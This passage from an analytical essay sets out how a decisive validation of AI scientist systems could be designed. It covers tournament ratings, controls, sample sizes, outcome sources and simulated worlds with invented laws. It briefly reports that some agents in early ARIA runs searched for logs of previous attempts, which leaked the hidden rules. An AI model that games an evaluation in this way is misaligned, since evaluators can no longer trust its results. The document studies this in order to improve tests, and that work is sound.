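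On 177 examples labelled by experts, 85 per cent of the ideas accepted by a single-call judge were real matches. When two analysts debated and an evaluator decided, the figure was 100 per cent, but this judge found only 30 per cent of the real matches. It accepted at most about 53 examples, too few to rule out a true error rate of several per cent. Salimi and colleagues also used these examples to choose among versions of the judge, so the result is probably better than it would be on new ones. Debate did reduce false acceptances, which partly supports Co-Scientist's design. However, these debaters could check a published abstract, while debaters in a hypothesis tournament have no answer to consult.

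Training against the stricter judge seems to have produced better ideas. On 30 open questions in computer science, experts rated the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model's. The trained model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 3.13 compared with 3.29. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these scores are predictions. The trained model also wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel. The experts did not rate a version without this step, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from training and how much from selection.

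## What a decisive validation would look like

Researchers have tested parts of the argument separately, with exam questions, tabulated claims and a few highly rated drugs. A decisive test would take early and late hypotheses from one system, including both high-rated and low-rated ones, and check them all against results the system could not have seen.

### Early and late, high and low

Such a test can begin with ordinary runs. When a run ends, the investigators freeze every hypothesis, its rating, and the time the system wrote it. They then draw hypotheses at random from four groups: early high-rated, early low-rated, late high-rated, and late low-rated. The table gives invented success rates for a case where a quarter of early hypotheses and three quarters of late ones have high ratings.

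| Share that succeed | Early | Late, if ratings stay sound | Late, if ratings inflate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Low rating | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| All hypotheses | 20% | 40% | 20% |

Comparing high-rated hypotheses with low-rated ones tests Premise 3, that the judge's preference tracks quality. The higher-rated hypotheses succeed more often in every column, so this comparison can't reveal inflation. To test Premise 4, that the preference still tracks quality inside the loop, the investigators have to compare early and late hypotheses with the same rating, as Prentice's demanding criterion requires. If ratings stay sound, a high rating means a 50 per cent chance of success at any point in the run. If they inflate, that chance falls from 50 per cent at the start to 24 per cent at the end.

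*CytoCoScientist* could run part of this test with little extra work, because it checks its predictions against existing patient data and logs each prediction before the check. But only the four top-rated candidates from each round go forward. Including a few randomly chosen lower-rated candidates would show whether higher-rated ones do better in the check.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

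Late hypotheses are probably longer and more detailed, so an assessor could often guess when the system wrote them. Someone outside the test should therefore reduce each hypothesis to a central claim and specific predictions, and write down which results would confirm those predictions. The laboratory then receives only a code number and instructions for the experiment.

A decisive validation would score each proposal's central claim separately from its specific predictions. KIRA6 slowed leukaemia cells, as proposed, but the prediction about MOLM-13 cells was wrong. If rewriting mostly adds detail, central claims would be correct as often as before, but fewer proposals would be entirely correct.

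Investigators should also record novelty separately, because a system can raise its success rate by moving toward safe ideas. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes one round in a series of blinded drug-discovery contests, in which 23 teams chose 1,739 compounds that might bind to a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. The organisers asked for new kinds of molecule, and more than 85 per cent of the compounds were chemically novel. Yet 27 of the 28 that passed the first round of testing imitated the same part of the protein's natural partner, as the known binders did. In a test of hypotheses, the investigators should search the literature beforehand, mark the ideas that already have support, and report the success rate of those ideas separately.

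### Compute budgets and controls

To test whether more compute improves the hypotheses, investigators would randomly assign each research goal to a short run or a long one with ten times the compute. If scientists chose the run length, they might give the long runs to the goals they found most promising, and better results would then not show that the extra compute had helped.

The investigators must also record how much compute each run uses, which may be well below its limit. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had language models explore simulated rooms in which one physical law had changed. Of 12 models, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered any of the laws. Raising its limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because it stopped after about 40 either way.

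For each goal with a long run, the investigators would compare the winning hypothesis with several alternatives. They would use the same amount of compute to produce each alternative except the one from the short run.

| Compared with the winner of the long run | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Winner of a short run, on other goals | Does more compute help? |
| Random hypothesis from the same long run | Does the ranking pick out better hypotheses? |
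| Judge's favourite among many independent drafts | Does feedback add anything to drafting and choosing? |
| Winner of a loop with shuffled match results | Does it matter which hypotheses the judge preferred? |

The independent drafts could follow the control in *Duel-Evolve* (2026). That control takes separate answers from the same language model, has the same judge compare them in pairs, and fits Bradley-Terry ratings in the same way. It leaves out only the rewriting, so any remaining difference must come from the rewriting loop.

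This control could turn out either way. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that independent sampling holds up well against systems that evolve programs over many generations. But evolution did far better than independent sampling in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), where a language model designed what a learning program observes and what earns it a reward. On two grid-world tasks, the programs succeeded 97 and 76 per cent of the time with the best evolved designs, and about 2 and 1 per cent on average with 30 independent ones. Even the best of the 30 fell far short. The feedback in that loop was the measured success of trained programs, so the result is evidence for loops that learn from outcomes, but not for loops that learn from a judge's opinions.

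In the shuffled loop, coin flips decide which hypotheses the system rewrites, and the model writes each debate to fit the outcome of the flip. The real judge ranks only the finished pool. This arm can't replace the independent drafts, because false feedback may make the hypotheses worse. When Yang and Shi let GPT-6 Astra read real experimental results, 50 per cent of its claims about their first table were true, compared with about 19 per cent when the results were shuffled and about 69 per cent when they were withheld. Someone who compared only the real and shuffled versions would have concluded that reading the results made the claims more accurate.

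A last comparison group should come from outside the system. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried medical prediction programs and proposed 601 relationships in the data that were not on a list of known ones. When the researchers tested these on data they had set aside, 11 per cent held. That figure would be hard to interpret without a comparison. It was better than chance, since 6 per cent of 348 random pairs held, but worse than the 28 per cent for the 101 strongest candidates from a separate scan. In a drug test, the equivalent of the random pairs would be drugs drawn at random from a catalogue.

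### How many hypotheses to test

The number of hypotheses needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Success rates to tell apart | Hypotheses per group |
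|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1.6% and 3.2% | about 1,430 |

The last row of the table starts from the success rate in the first round of CACHE #3, where 28 of 1,739 compounds passed. *Cache*, a report from a team in an earlier CACHE contest, cites typical hit rates of 0.01 to 0.14 per cent for ordinary laboratory screening and averages of about 7 per cent for computer searches of very large chemical libraries. Because rates vary so much between tests, the investigators would need a small pilot to find out which row applies to them.

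The published laboratory studies fall far short of these numbers. The leukaemia study tested eight single drugs and the fibrosis study tested 25, and neither included a low-rated group. With five drugs in each of two groups, a standard exact test would detect a difference between success rates of 20 and 40 per cent only about 3 per cent of the time.

A full trial might give the system 160 goals, each to find an approved drug that slows a particular line of cancer cells. The cell lines' responses to the drugs would have to be unpublished, so that the system couldn't find the answers through its search. The system would do short runs for half the goals and long runs for the other half.

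- The winners of the 160 runs provide 80 hypotheses for each budget.
- The other three comparisons in the table of controls add 80 hypotheses each, on the goals with long runs.
- Sampling one hypothesis from each of the four rating groups in 50 of the long runs adds 200. With the invented rates above, this is enough to distinguish 50 per cent from 24 per cent among highly rated hypotheses.
- Random drugs from a catalogue add another 80.

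The total is 680 tests, about 40 per cent as many as the first round of CACHE #3. *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain* describes a CACHE budget of 75 molecules or $10,000, whichever came first, which is about $133 per molecule if both limits are reached. At that price, 680 drugs would cost about $91,000, not counting the work of running the assays.

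Repeated ideas would reduce the effective size of the trial. The 240 claims that Yang and Shi's selection procedure kept over 24 runs included only 93 different ones. When they allowed for this, the 90 per cent interval for the gain in R widened from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. A drug trial would have the same problem if the same few drugs won on many cell lines.

### Rating the hypotheses again

While the laboratory works, the investigators can run a sample of goals at both short and long lengths, then enter the winners in one new tournament. This tests Premise 1 by measuring actual compute instead of position within a run. To test Premise 2, the original judge can compare early and late hypotheses directly, seeing each pair in both orders.

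Experts and judges from model families that played no part in the runs should then compare the same pairs. About 85 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of 65 per cent for the later hypotheses. Everyone should judge each pair twice, once in full and once with each hypothesis reduced to a short statement of its central claim. If the preference for later hypotheses disappears in the short versions, it came from the supporting detail or the presentation.

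Outside judges can't replace outcomes, because they may share the original judge's biases, and their agreement with experts varies by field. In *Before the Action* (2026), experts and a language-model judge each made 1,500 comparisons between hypotheses, and each set of comparisons was used to rank the models that wrote them. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.90 overall but only 0.53 in biomedicine. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 95 per cent of model pairs overall and about 76 per cent in biomedicine. Model rankings average over many hypotheses, so agreement about a single hypothesis would probably be lower.

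### Where the outcomes could come from

| Source of outcomes | Cost and speed | Closeness to real research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assays | Expensive; weeks or months | High | Each assay tests a narrow claim and makes errors |
| Findings published after the model's training data end | Cheap to score; months or years of waiting | High | Answers leak, and failures often go unpublished |
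| Tabulated benchmarks | Almost free; immediate | Low to moderate | Claims have a fixed form, and models may have seen the table |
| Simulated worlds with invented laws | Cheap; hours | Low | Knowledge of the real literature is little help |

Laboratory assays come closest to measuring what a scientist wants to know, but one assay is rarely enough. In CACHE #3, 302 compounds passed the first screen or gave unclear results, and fewer than one in ten of these passed the later tests. Assays can also miss compounds that bind. X-ray crystallography showed 44 compounds attached to the protein, but half of them had not shown clear binding in the other assays.

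Automation may lower the cost of testing hypotheses. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast, using language models to propose hypotheses and experiments and to interpret the results. A laboratory like this could test low-rated hypotheses as routinely as high-rated ones.

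In AI research, too, either people or machines can carry out the ideas being tested. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out the 43 human and AI ideas. At an average of 103 hours, that is about $2,660 per idea, before reviews and computing. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a program that implements ideas and runs the experiments. It could handle a large fraction of the ideas they gave it. A fair test would count the rest as a separate kind of failure, since leaving them out would favour systems that write vague or overambitious proposals.

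The easiest way to check hypotheses in the natural sciences is to compare them with published findings, as with the bioRxiv papers, but those findings can soon end up in the training data of newer models. *SciPredict* draws its 405 questions from studies published after March 2025, and a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on those studies. Waiting for new papers avoids this problem, but even the 30 months that Jiang allowed may be too short for someone to pursue a good idea.

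Clinical trials reduce the problem of missing failures, because researchers register them before the results are known. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving language models the details known at the start of 200 to 500 completed trials and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. It predicts that models will be too optimistic about the failed trials, because they learned from a literature that favours positive results. The same trials could also be used as tournament matches, in which a judge picks the more promising of two drugs for a disease. This would test Premise 3 inexpensively on real outcomes, but it would not test Premise 4, because nobody can revise a trial that has already ended.

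Tabulated benchmarks, such as those Yang and Shi used, suit repeated tests of the loop because they settle every claim immediately. However, the claims they test leave little room for persuasive detail.

### Worlds with invented laws

A simulated world lets investigators decide what is true. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five such worlds, in chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, and published the results in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026). Each world has about five rules that differ from Earth's. A system called Albert proposes hypotheses, chooses one to test and runs experiments with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours before it submits a theory. Albert found all five chemistry rules with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With either model, it found no more than three of the five rules in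 ecology, physics or genetics.

The agency keeps the rules secret so that they do not enter training data, but information still leaked in early runs, when some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, treat this as a fault in the test and now isolate each run. Anyone who runs Co-Scientist on one goal under several conditions would need to do the same.

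ARIA's scoring would need to change before it could detect rating inflation. It does not penalise false rules, so a system can add plausible but wrong claims without lowering its score. Language models also grade the theories, although people check many of the grades. The published score uses the best of three runs. If a model had an even chance of finding each of five rules, it would find 2.5 on average in one run but about 3.4 in the best of three. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) relies less on graders because it also requires a working formula for how particles move in its simulated universe, and a program can compare the formula's predictions with what happens there.

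One of the simulated rooms in Yang, Wang and colleagues' study has ordinary physics, so there is no altered law to find. Across the 12 models, 36 per cent of reports on that room claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation. A test of a tournament could include the same kind of control.

Albert also runs experiments as it goes, unlike the original Co-Scientist. To reproduce the closed loop, the investigators could give every run the same fixed record of measurements from a world and allow no further experiments. The system would write, rank and rewrite possible laws, and the world's hidden rules would determine which were true. The investigators could repeat this in hundreds of worlds, enough to compare many budgets. But this test mainly measures reasoning from data, whereas much of Co-Scientist's value may come from combining published findings. Rating inflation in these worlds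 would be a warning about the method, but it would not prove that the same thing happens in biology.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real science. It altered published formulas, for example by adding a term to a law about earthquake shaking, and hid the new versions in simulators based on real data. The 14 models tested recovered the published part 92 per cent of the time for formulas they could all recite, and 61 per cent for formulas none could. They recovered the complete altered law only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, whether or not they knew the original, so leakage seems to give little help in finding the new terms.

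### What each result would imply

| Ratings with more compute | Outcomes with more compute | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise, and by more than in the controls | The premises hold in this field, and the ratings can be used to track progress there |
| Rise | Rise, but no more than with independent drafts | Compute helps, but the feedback adds nothing |
| Rise | Stay flat, while high ratings still beat low ones at each stage | Premise 3 holds and Premise 4 fails; the ratings help to choose hypotheses but not to measure progress |
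| Rise | Stay flat, and high ratings do no better than low ones | Premise 3 fails; the tournament measures only the judge's taste |
| Rise | Rise and then fall | The loop helps up to a point, and runs should stop near the peak |

That row needs at least three budgets, and preferably more, because two are not enough to detect a rise followed by a fall. Simulated worlds could locate the likely peak before a laboratory spends money looking for it.

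A study that found no difference could also have missed a real one. If 20 per cent of hypotheses succeeded in each of two groups of 80, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 12 percentage points either side of zero. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 490 hypotheses per group.

Outcomes can stay flat because the system writes no better hypotheses or because the judge overlooks better ones. Huang and colleagues separated these explanations on real scientific data. They had GPT-5.4-mini propose several laws for each problem and choose one. As the number of proposals rose from 5 to 20, the best available scores rose by 4.5 points out of 100 for fit to new data and 5.3 for scientific validity. The scores of the laws it chose rose by less than 2 points on each measure, so the model mostly failed to pick the better candidates that the extra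 compute had produced.

Even with better feedback, hypotheses might not improve steadily. Si, Yang and colleagues used the results of real experiments to guide the search for AI research ideas, and most models still stopped improving early. A trial in a simulated world should include a loop that receives true outcomes. If that loop also levels off, something besides the judge is also limiting improvement.

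### Ranking when tests are scarce

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. This is a good reason to rank hypotheses internally. A laboratory that can afford only five experiments must somehow choose them from several hundred ideas, and even a weak ranking can save it months of work.

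But measuring progress requires much more of the ratings than choosing from a finished list does, because a given rating must mean the same thing early and late. Gottweis and colleagues themselves call for metrics that go beyond current ranking systems.

Validation is also possible when tests are scarce, because the many institutions that helped develop and test Co-Scientist could share the work. If 100 laboratories each tested one highly rated hypothesis and one drawn at random from the lower half of the same list, the 100 results in each group would be enough to distinguish a 20 per cent success rate from 40 per cent. The laboratories would need to register both hypotheses and their ratings beforehand and report every failure. They could also test Premise 4 if each ran one extra experiment, on a hypothesis drawn from the first tenth of its run.
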